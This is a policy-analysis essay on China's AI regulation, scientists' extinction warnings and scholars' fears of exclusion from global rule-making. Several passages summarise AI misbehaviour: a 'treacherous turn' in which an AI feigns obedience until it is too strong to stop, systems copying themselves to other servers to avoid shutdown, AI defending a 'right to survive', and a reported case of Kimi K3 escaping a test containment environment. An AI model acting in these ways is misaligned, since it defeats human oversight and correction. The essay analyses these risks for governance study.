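The security assessment came from an older rule for internet services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A company therefore needed an assessment if its service might influence many people, regardless of what the model could do. A firm would probably have needed one for a teenagers' chatbot, but not for a model that could help design a pathogen if it supplied that model only to a few laboratories.

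China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in a draft standard on 11 October 2023. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the committee listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and special requirements for certain services. Testers had to check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent had to pass. They also had to ask the model 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers had to be acceptable.

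A model could therefore pass with 160 bad items in the training sample and 100 bad answers. Regulators can tolerate that margin when the harm is an insult or a forbidden political remark, which censors can delete afterwards. The same margin would offer no protection against a model that gave working instructions for a nerve agent one time in ten. Tests for dangerous capabilities also differ in that they measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Testers might check whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or copy itself to another machine. None of the five groups covers abilities like these.

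The standard was finalised in April 2025, still with 31 categories of risk, from content and discrimination to service reliability. Concordia AI still saw some promise in the system, because regulators who already register models and set numerical pass marks could add frontier risks later. Registration moved quickly, with eleven companies reportedly completing their filings and receiving approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect.

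### Signs of wider worry in 2023

Other Chinese officials and scholars were thinking about more than content that year. The science ministry, whose expert committee had written the 2021 norm on human control, came closest to imposing a burdensome rule. In October 2023 it and nine other departments finalised a system of ethics reviews for science and technology that took effect on 1 December. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields had to set up review committees of at least seven members, and researchers had to document a project's risks and their plans to reduce them.

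For the most sensitive work, local or ministerial authorities had to arrange an independent expert review before development began. The list included highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. This could cover many advanced AI systems, and the review applied at a stage that the generative AI measures did not cover. A Party commission on science and technology approved the review system, which placed burdens on Chinese institutions that no foreign forum had asked for, so it is better evidence of concern than anything Chinese diplomats said that autumn. But the same list included algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, so content security was again part of the purpose. The ministry also left "highly autonomous" vague, and Concordia AI thought the review system's importance would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

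On 15 August, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state-overseen think tank, published a model AI law that proposed much heavier duties. It included a "negative list" of risky AI activities that would require a government permit. Applicants would need staff who understood human supervision and the technical means of keeping AI safe and controllable, and the criteria for a permit included preventing loss of control. People would have to be able to intervene in a listed service, or take it over, at any point in its automated operation. Each year, an independent body would review developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run.

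The scholars were vague about which harms their risk assessments should cover, and Concordia AI thought they mostly meant cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination. But in a statement with the draft, they mentioned "emergent" properties, meaning abilities that appear in a model without anyone planning them. Their law had no official force. The State Council had put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but three years later China still had none. At a UN meeting in August 2026, the foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo said only that China was speeding up research into AI legislation. Although the model law is good evidence of what some legal experts feared, it is weak evidence about the government, especially since Concordia AI did not count the academy among the main influences on AI policy.

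Local governments included some precautions in their plans for growth. In plans from spring 2023, Beijing's municipal officials called the need for computing power "urgent", Heide reports. They also wanted security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", which trigger assessments under the national rules too. Shanghai and Guangdong followed in November, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*. Shanghai officials proposed a national centre to test large models for capabilities, safety/security and ethics. Guangdong officials wanted stricter supervision for riskier uses of AI and early warning of risks and catastrophes from artificial general intelligence.

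Guangdong's plan stands out because provincial officials had nothing to gain abroad by mentioning catastrophe. They published it about two weeks after the Bletchley summit and may have borrowed the language from there, but borrowed language can still reflect real worry. Chinese leaders often try policies locally before adopting them nationally, so such plans are of some use in predicting national policy. But neitherShanghai's plan nor Guangdong's named a capability that would stop a company from releasing a model, and both were mainly about innovation.

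The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, named loss of control as a risk in a paper that same November. A month earlier it had joined an industry association, the AI Industry Alliance, in a project on aligning AI with human values, which the alliance called "increasingly urgent". About two years later, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT again, ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Researchers could have held that view in 2023 too, sincerely acknowledging the danger without giving it priority or wanting rules against it.

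### Frontier risk enters the guidance

From 2024, official guidance described catastrophic risk openly. In September of that year, two months after the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The framework also covered the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

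In the second version, a year later, the committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect the long-term survival of humanity, as China Daily reported.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. In its Chinese preface, the committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better ones. It asked whether the speed and direction of the technology might outrun human foresight and control, and said the question called for vigilance. The committee also added an appendix on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering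 questions. But in the framework's principles, it still called innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, but no legal duty to test for the dangers the committee describes.

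The frameworks also have a diplomatic purpose. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third version, TC260 issued the first two to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The 2026 edition includes a complete English text. A domestic document also written for foreigners is less useful than an order to Chinese companies for telling whether policymakers were concerned about AI risk or feared exclusion from global governance. But it contains dozens of pages of technical advice for developers, which suggests that impressing foreign governments wasn't the only aim.

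China's new national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note this in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and infer that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. They may be right, but an "AI security incident" could also be a large cyberattack or the mass spread of false news. TC260's emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, published in September 2025, divide incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

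In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, similar to those developers had accepted in Seoul. They promised to test models before and after release, including by "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In July 2025 the commitments were extended to cover misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was not among the signatories. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. These are the right kinds of test, but they are voluntary and outsiders cannot check them.

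In October 2025 China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on monitoring and assessing AI risks. The clause could have made the guidance binding, but Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it.

### The position in late 2026

By autumn 2026 Chinese officials were writing rules for more autonomous AI. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. They wanted developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies also listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. That phrase covers much more than catastrophe and would include an agent deleting the wrong files.

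A binding regulation from April 2026 covered AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction. Between the draft and the final version, regulators narrowed its scope and softened a duty to have a person take over in a crisis, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that most of these changes made compliance easier, though protection for children became stricter. The process was much the same as in 2023.

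In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen had warned that advanced US models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Rules for Chinese developers would do little to reduce that danger, and a minister who worries about it may want China to build stronger AI sooner.

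Zhang, Kodama and colleagues concluded in 2026 that China's rules dealt mainly with harmful content and security problems, and much less with preventing catastrophe. They recommended that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk.

### Whether thin rules mean thin concern

China's regulators had the power to order tests. Within months they ordered detailed tests for content, but they ordered none for dangerous capabilities. A sceptic can argue from this that they can't have been very worried about those capabilities.

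The strength of this argument depends on what worried officials would have done. Suppose again that a government worried about catastrophe would have a 60% chance of ordering such tests, and an unworried one a 20% chance. The chance of not ordering them would then be 40% for the worried government and 80% for the unworried one. Since the worried government is half as likely to order no tests, their absence would lower the odds that the government was worried from even to 1 to 2.

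A common explanation for the lack of tests is that Chinese models trailed the frontier in 2023. If the best US models could not yet help a novice build a weapon, weaker Chinese ones could hardly do so, and testing them would have cost money and found little. Even worried officials might then have had only a 30% chance of ordering tests. That would make the likelihood ratio seven to eight, so the lack of tests would be almost no evidence of whether officials were worried. Other governments were also slow. California's law requiring large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk took effect only in January 2026.

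The reply explains 2023 better than it explains 2026. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that Chinese and other open-weight models (those anyone can download) had in some cases narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute that was supposed to contain it. Regulators now have Chinese models to test, so if the lag had been the only obstacle, binding tests for dangerous capabilities should be appearing by now. Official guidance has moved in the direction the reply predicts, but the law has not.

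The cost to industry probably explains much of the rest. The Party clearly cares about content security, yet in 2023 its regulators dropped the three-month deadline and the fines because they wanted AI companies to grow. Lenient rules on a risk therefore don't prove that regulators were indifferent to it. But they kept a compulsory test for content and created none for catastrophic risks, which suggests that they considered catastrophe the less pressing danger at the time.

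## What Chinese scientists and surveys said about the danger

While China's regulators were drafting tests for forbidden content in 2023, some of the scientists who advise the government were warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Their warnings are the most direct evidence that influential people in China feared catastrophic risk that year. They are weaker evidence of what policymakers thought, because policymakers also heard from experts with different worries.

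### Five advisers

Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, had the closest known link to the top leadership. He directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and sat on several high-level government advisory bodies for science and technology. Xue Lan, the only policy scholar of the five, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and advised the State Council. Zeng Yi, a member of the same committee, ran a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had advised UNESCO on AI ethics.

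Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin owed their influence more to reputation than to a government post. Yao returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at US universities and set up a highly selective Tsinghua computing programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

### Gao's 2021 paper

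*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of losing control of AI, came out two years before the Bletchley summit. It examined what might go wrong with a system as capable as a person across many tasks. Gao is the last of the seven authors, a position that in computing usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is listed just before him.

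Their argument for catastrophe runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can see how a neural network reaches its decisions, so nobody can confirm that it is still pursuing the goal its developers intended.
2. People can control the first version of a general AI. But a system that is able to redesign itself could take over that work, and each improvement would make the next one easier, until people no longer understood the result.
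3. Early tests would not reveal the danger. A weak system has to obey, but one that can plan might behave well until it is too strong to stop. The authors took this idea, the "treacherous turn", from Western writing on superintelligence.
4. If such an "intelligence explosion" happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

The paper's main remedy was to give the system safe motives before it became powerful, though it acknowledged that this would be hard. An AI told to make people smile, for example, might do it by stimulating their facial muscles. The paper called for humanity to design a "controlled" intelligence explosion and did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

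The paper is better at raising concerns than at proposing solutions. A 2026 blog essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, describes it as meandering and conceptually confused. One passage recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, but the next paragraph concludes that only a simulation of a whole human brain would work.

The paper's date and audience matter more than its quality for judging its authors' motives. They wrote in Chinese for Chinese engineers, well before any government proposed the forums of 2023, so they were very unlikely to be seeking an invitation. But they also complained that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about making general AI safe, which is evidence that few shared their worry. The journal printed the paper in a collection on AI security and "autonomously controllable" development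 (自主可控), so the editors were evidently concerned with technological self-reliance as well as with losing control of AI.

### The warnings of 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 370 experts and executives had signed at launch. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), three were Chinese: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. They made up less than one per cent of the signatories, and the one-sentence statement did not commit them to any policy.

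Five days later the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, carried an article in which Zeng called for urgent global regulation. In the version on a research institute's website, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, Zeng (2023) argued that countries should jointly guard global safety while sharing the benefits of AI. The newspaper's editors would not have printed the article if the subject had been off limits, but its English-language readers were mostly foreigners.

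The Beijing Academy's day-long safety forum in June was aimed more at people in the field in China. Neither of the country's two main AI conferences had previously held a session devoted to the dangers of frontier AI. Concordia AI co-hosted the forum, which makes it a participant in this debate as well as one of the main sources on it. It discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the senior figures who spoke publicly about the risks that year, compared AI to nuclear technology and said that, given the choice, humankind might have done best never to discover uranium.

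In July, Zeng repeated his warning of human extinction to the Security Council, which had invited him as an expert. He had also written that a future superintelligence might see people the way people see ants.

The scientists made their most detailed demands on 26 October, when twenty-four researchers released a paper that *Science* published in revised form the following May. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) described a race to build systems that pursue goals by themselves. Developers train such systems with reward signals that capture only part of what they want, so a system can learn the wrong goal. A capable enough system might then acquire money and allies, or copy itself to other servers so that nobody could switch it off. People might also hand over control voluntarily, because checking an AI's decisions takes time and effort, and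 competitors who skipped the checks would get ahead. The researchers wrote that, at worst, humanity could become extinct.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to register frontier models and test them for dangerous capabilities. Four of its authors worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai who sat on the science ministry's committee with Xue.

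In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing plans for governing AI "fall critically short". They also criticised rules that leave out systems still in research and development. They named no country in that criticism, but China's July measures on generative AI left out such systems. An adviser to China's cabinet had therefore signed a text by whose standard his own government's rules were inadequate.

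The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took place at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire on 18–20 October. It was a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened it with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended, and some of them signed a joint statement. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, lists four signers from China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, an adviser to and former chairman of the Beijing Academy.

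The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) made public a statement clearly timed to influence the Bletchley summit. It appeared on 31 October, the day before the summit. The signers said that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to agree on red lines and to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. No Chinese regulator required anything similar.

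| Document | Signers from China | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan | Making the risk of extinction a global priority |
| Paper on extreme risks, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics; registration and testing of frontier models |
| First International Dialogue, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | A third of AI research budgets for safety and governance; registration and outside audits; red lines that trigger a shutdown |
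| Second International Dialogue, March 2024 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and others, including company figures | Red lines against self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |

The eleven Chinese signatures of 2023 came from only seven people, and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all three documents. The second Dialogue, held in Beijing, brought in people closer to government and business, such as Fu Ying, a former diplomat, and Zhang Peng, who ran Zhipu AI, a leading developer of large models. The head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed in a personal capacity.

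Gao Wen appears in none of the 2023 rows, but in November and December he wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and the Party's publicity department. He mentioned the risk that general AI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI that was controllable and aligned with human values, as Concordia AI reported in *The State of AI Safety in China*. The articles came after the Bletchley summit, so they can't explain why China attended. But they were written for a Party audience, so they probably weren't meant to impress foreigners.

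Researchers also worked on the problem, which takes more effort than signing a statement. Concordia AI counted about six Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models between April and October 2023, and nearly fifteen a month in the following six months. Part of that rise probably reflects the worldwide boom in research on large models. Most of the leading groups were at universities. According to Sheehan, China's leading AI companies published relatively little on safety, unlike their US counterparts.

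### What other experts worried about

Officials also received assessments that AI was dangerous for other reasons. Arcesati and Creemers discuss several translated examples in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. In a white paper on AI-generated content, researchers at the think tank CAICT treated online information and network security as the main concerns. Two academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, feared that ChatGPT would sway public opinion, expose sensitive government data, make crime easier and put many people out of work. They also thought the United States was using its lead in AI to preserve its dominance. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University concluded from the documents that the state's first priority was managing risks, particularly threats to the regime such as undesirable content.

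The security services had similar priorities. In September 2023 the minister of state security called generative AI a frequent tool of "cognitive and public opinion warfare". Two months later the ministry warned on social media about data theft, cyberattacks, the poisoning of training data, and threats to economic and military security. An engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, wrote that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence, but the engineer's article was mainly about political, military, economic and cyber threats.

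Several prominent scientists doubted that catastrophe was the right thing to worry about. The 2021 paper cites the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua's view that mainstream researchers were not trying to build general AI and should not. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as clever as humans, but had lost it "while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks already behaved unpredictably. At that time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about bias and deepfake fraud. But he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

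Gao described general AI as a distant possibility at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, while Yao called for research to shift urgently towards safety. Someone can believe both that a machine smarter than people would be catastrophic by default and that nobody will build one soon. A government that accepted both of Gao's points would have reason to fund some research but little reason to rush regulation.

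Another doubt is about whose interests the language of risk serves. An essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds that "AI risk is constructed", though it does not deny that the dangers are real. It argues that whoever decides which risks are "unacceptable" also shapes markets and perhaps the world order. It therefore advises policymakers to pursue their own agenda in negotiations while taking others' genuine concerns seriously.

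### What the surveys can show

Polls add little evidence of how the Chinese public saw the danger. In early March 2024, The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed news outlet, ran a poll in which 63 per cent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, so the sample did not represent the population. The pollsters did not define "loss of control", so respondents could have been thinking of killer robots or of a recommendation algorithm that nobody at the company running it understands. The pollsters also did not ask whether the benefits of AI were worth the danger.

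Respondents to an earlier survey of AI scholars and the public tended to think that general AI posed an existential risk but that people should develop it anyway, which suggests they thought the risk was manageable. Concordia AI tentatively drew the same conclusion from the polling available by 2024, but warned that none of the polls had a fully representative sample.

Neither survey was designed to find out what officials thought. Even a perfect poll of the public would be weak evidence of the motives behind Chinese diplomacy in 2023, since there is no sign that the leadership was responding to popular fear of AI. A good survey of AI researchers would be more useful, because it could show how many of their colleagues shared Yao and Zeng's views.

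### From scientists to policymakers

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, described the Chinese scholars who worried about existential risk as an "influential minority". They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and collected statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. This method cannot measure how common such statements are, because it leaves out everyone who disagreed or never raised the subject. Wasil and Durgin say they did not set out to describe the debate over how likely the risks are.

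The signers were also an unusually international group. Yao had spent most of his career in the United States. Zhang Hongjiang was a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering, Zeng worked with UNESCO, and Xue headed a Tsinghua college for students from around the world. Western organisers invited people they already knew. These ties could have exposed the scientists to Western arguments or given them a professional reason to repeat them.

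People outside that circle were also worried. In 2020 Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Fang and Gao had closer ties to the security and political establishment than most of the signers, and both raised the danger before doing so could bring any benefit abroad.

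Chinese academics' access to policymakers doesn't guarantee influence. Sheehan says clearer official statements followed the scientists' warnings, but the dates only partly support this. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out on the day the first Dialogue opened and eight days before the October paper appeared. The Dialogue and the paper therefore can't have shaped the Initiative's text, although Xue and others may have given the same advice in private. Xi's words on human control may even have made it safer for Chinese scientists to sign the warnings.

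The scientists' vocabulary appeared in official guidance in February 2024, when TC260 issued, as a technical document, the security requirements it had drafted in October 2023. TC260 told providers to be cautious about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", but set no test for these abilities. It was more specific about users, requiring providers to suspend anyone who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row.

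Around the same time, China's main state funder of basic science invited its first proposals on aligning AI with human values. The call was worth three million yuan, about $400,000, and alignment and safety accounted for two of its six research topics. The scientists had asked for a third of all AI research spending. The Beijing Academy had hosted the 2023 safety forum, but when Premier Li Qiang visited it in March 2024, the only reference to AI safety in the public materials was on a slide that the academy presented.

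Some of the same scientists later helped to create CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment thought the government backed it mainly to gain a part in global discussions, though the scientists may have had different reasons.

### Did officials approve the warnings to buy time?

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, was surprised to see prominent Chinese academics sign the October paper, because Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions and demands. "I wouldn't be surprised if they had already cleared" it with some officials, he told Henshall and Gordon (2023) in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Approval could mean that officials shared the concern, or that they saw another advantage in the safety debate, such as buying time for China's own AI development.

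The second possibility makes strategic sense. Bengio and colleagues wanted the few most powerful systems to get the closest scrutiny, and in 2023 those were American. If US companies moved a third of their research budgets to safety, or stopped training when they reached a red line, Chinese companies could narrow the gap. Drexel added that Beijing might push harder for strict international measures if its leaders decided that export controls had made it impossible to keep up.

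Huang Tiejun's decision to sign an open letter in March 2023 fits this reading especially well. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked developers to pause for six months their work on models more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese laboratory had such a model, so a pause would not have set China back. The Beijing Academy has not been a major producer of safety research under Huang's leadership. Huang later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.

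Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang both signed the call for a third of funding to go to safety, but Concordia AI found that elsewhere they proposed a lower figure for companies, between 10 and 20 per cent of staff or funding. Even 10 per cent would have been a lot for a Chinese company trying to catch up, however, and people who only wanted to slow the Americans would have had no reason to propose it.

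*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the best reason to doubt that the warnings were a show for foreigners. Most of the remarks it collects are in Chinese, and many come from talks given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. A campaign to slow down American companies would need to reach Americans. These talks mainly made the Chinese public and Chinese engineers more worried, which a government in a hurry to develop AI would have little reason to want.

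The timing also counts against the theory. Fang wrote in 2020 and Gao's group in 2021, and Yao had been raising AI safety in public talks since about 2020. The Party then thought China was level with the United States or close to it, so it would have seen no need to buy time. The theory is more plausible for people who took up the subject only after ChatGPT, but the same essay suggests that some of them may have had the less sinister motive of wanting to be seen among the world's far-sighted technologists.

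These replies are evidence of the scientists' sincerity, but not of what officials were thinking. Drexel was guessing about clearance, and any official who approved the paper may simply have seen no harm in it. An official who feared AI would have let the scientists sign, but so would one who wanted well-known Chinese names in the discussion a week before Bletchley, or one who hoped American companies would slow down.

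## What Chinese scholars and advisers wrote about exclusion

In 2023, some prominent Chinese scientists warned of extinction, while the country's specialists in international relations wrote mostly about who would make the rules. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank under the Shanghai city government, published the fullest version of the specialists' case that October. In *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) argued that a few Western governments were trying to take control of AI rule-making and that China should work to shape the rules itself.

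### The Shanghai report

Lu and colleagues thought AI rules were still at an early stage and wanted the UN to lead. They thought the AI agency that Guterres supported, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, might become the basic structure of future rules. But they accused the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of "attempting to monopolize dominance" over rule-making.

In their account, Washington works with a different group of allies on each subject. It coordinates military AI through NATO and AUKUS, its pact with Britain and Australia. It works on technical standards through the Quad, with Australia, India and Japan, and through a trade and technology council with the EU. On values, it uses the Summit for Democracy to consult like-minded partners before promoting their shared view to the rest of the world. They also suspected that Britain planned its AI safety summit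 partly to get an international AI regulator based in London.

One of their examples, a Dutch summit on military AI in February 2023, is weak. They describe it as part of a Western "alliance of consensus" and point out that Russia was not invited. But the hosts invited more than 80 countries, a Chinese delegate spoke, and China signed the closing statement along with the United States, as the same report later mentions.

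They blamed developing countries' weak position partly on backward AI industries and partly on a lack of motivation, and concluded that China would have to speak for these countries.

The report sorts international AI rules into five areas: ethics, international security, technical safety, innovation and social development. Under technical safety, it calls for effective human supervision of AI systems, research into how the systems reach decisions, and tests for dangerous capabilities. It describes the problem of aligning AI with human values and quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It does not dismiss these arguments about catastrophic risk, but none of its recommendations deals with loss of control.

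Instead they proposed five paths for China:

1. Work mainly through the UN.
2. Coordinate the positions of developing countries and represent them in negotiations.
3. Help those countries build AI industries, especially in "potential markets" such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East.
4. Set up talks on AI safety/security and stability with the United States, Britain and other technological powers, to find common ground and prevent miscalculation.
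5. Encourage Chinese technology companies to join international discussions and become the main force in rule-making.

The third path would also win customers for Chinese companies. Another reason to take part, given in the introduction, was that China could learn from more advanced ideas about governance and make AI safer at home. A government might act on either reason without fearing exclusion.

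### Discourse power

Chinese writers on this subject often use the term 话语权, usually translated as "discourse power", which means the ability to shape the terms, norms and rules that others adopt. Zhu and Su (2023) gave an example in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (roughly, "Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"), a paper from CISS, the Tsinghua security centre. They described how US officials promoted "responsible AI" at the Dutch summit. The Pentagon had issued six guidance documents on responsible AI, and a US defence official complained that China and Russia had published nothing comparable. If other governments accept the Pentagon's definition, China will have to explain in negotiations why it falls short. Zhu and Su objected that the US armed forces could write such policies sooner because they had better technology and more experience of using it in combat.

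Lu and colleagues published their report in Chinese and English. The Chinese original, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), is franker about what China should want. It uses 主导权, the power to lead or dominate, for both Western governments' aims and China's own. The English version uses a harsher word for the West's aims.

| Chinese term | Whose power | English version |
|---|---|---|
| 主导权 (leading or dominant power) | The United States, Britain and the Netherlands | "dominance" |
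| 主导权 | Countries that want to spread the views of their "small circles" | "dominant power" |
| 主导权 | China | "the initiative" |
| 话语权 (discourse power) | Britain | "international discourse" |
| 话语权 | Developing countries | "voice" |
| 话语权 | China, in SIIS's description of its own mission | Left out |

The translation gave foreign readers a milder version of China's ambitions, though the translator may only have wanted natural English. Beijing also used milder language in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published the same month, where it asked for more 发言权 (the right to speak) on behalf of developing countries.

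The Chinese wording matters when judging whether China feared exclusion, because wanting to lead is a different motive. A government that wanted discourse power would have reason to attend every forum and propose its own principles even if nobody was trying to keep it out. Lu and colleagues express both the fear and the ambition, often in the same paragraph, and their report doesn't show which mattered more.

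### Soft rules and barriers

Zhu and Su's paper is dated 23 March 2023, before the G7's Hiroshima summit and before Britain announced its own summit. The paper is mostly about military AI, but they also argued that the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" (non-binding principles and good practices) to gain an advantage and to build small circles that excluded China.

Zhu and Su's evidence came from 2019 and 2020. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China, published principles for AI. According to Zhu and Su, the text largely matched the tone of a US executive order on AI, and a White House official praised it as expressing the shared values of "like-minded democracies". The G20, which does include China, then adopted the principles as its own, so China endorsed a text that began in a forum where it had no seat.

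Zhu and Su's other example was the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed. The United States resisted at first because it thought cautious rules would hold back the technology. A French minister argued that the West needed common rules if it did not want to adopt the Chinese model of using AI to control the population. The United States eventually joined, and Zhu and Su thought it did so to avoid losing its leading role in making the rules. The complaint about exclusion had some basis, since at least one founder explicitly presented the group as an answer to China.

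These events came before ChatGPT and the chip controls of late 2022, so the fear of exclusion can't have been only a reaction to them. Some Chinese specialists already had a theory of how Western clubs make rules, and the new forums of 2023 fitted that theory.

Nearly three weeks after the Bletchley summit, Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, published an article on exclusion for foreign readers. In *Rules or barriers?*, Liang (2023) wrote that AI rebelling against humanity "still seems like a sci-fi plot". Liang thought it more realistic to worry that leading countries and companies would use rules to keep their lead and deny the Global South a fair chance to compete. Liang claimed that US chip bans had done little damage so far but thought it "a strong possibility" that Western governments would aim future AI rules at China. Liang feared exclusion without fearing AI itself,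 and a state-run magazine would probably not have printed the article if the government required writers to take loss of control seriously.

### A proposal to join everything

A local official proposed the most direct plan for avoiding exclusion in March 2024, at the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described the plan at an event in Washington a few weeks later. As The Washington Times reported, the official warned that the emergence of generative AI threatened to marginalise China in international governance. In the short term, the official proposed, China should take part in international AI forums "wherever and however they can", in Schaefer's words. In the medium term, it should support a global AI governance body within the UN, and in the long term, it should help shape an international regulator similar to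 the IAEA.

The newspaper identified the author only as "a local-level official", and the text of the proposal is not public, which is normal for these meetings. Yu explains in *Two Sessions on AI* that delegates may submit proposals for national policy, which the Chinese press then reports, but that the meetings have little legislative power. Officials, executives and professors all submit proposals, and these do not commit the government to anything.

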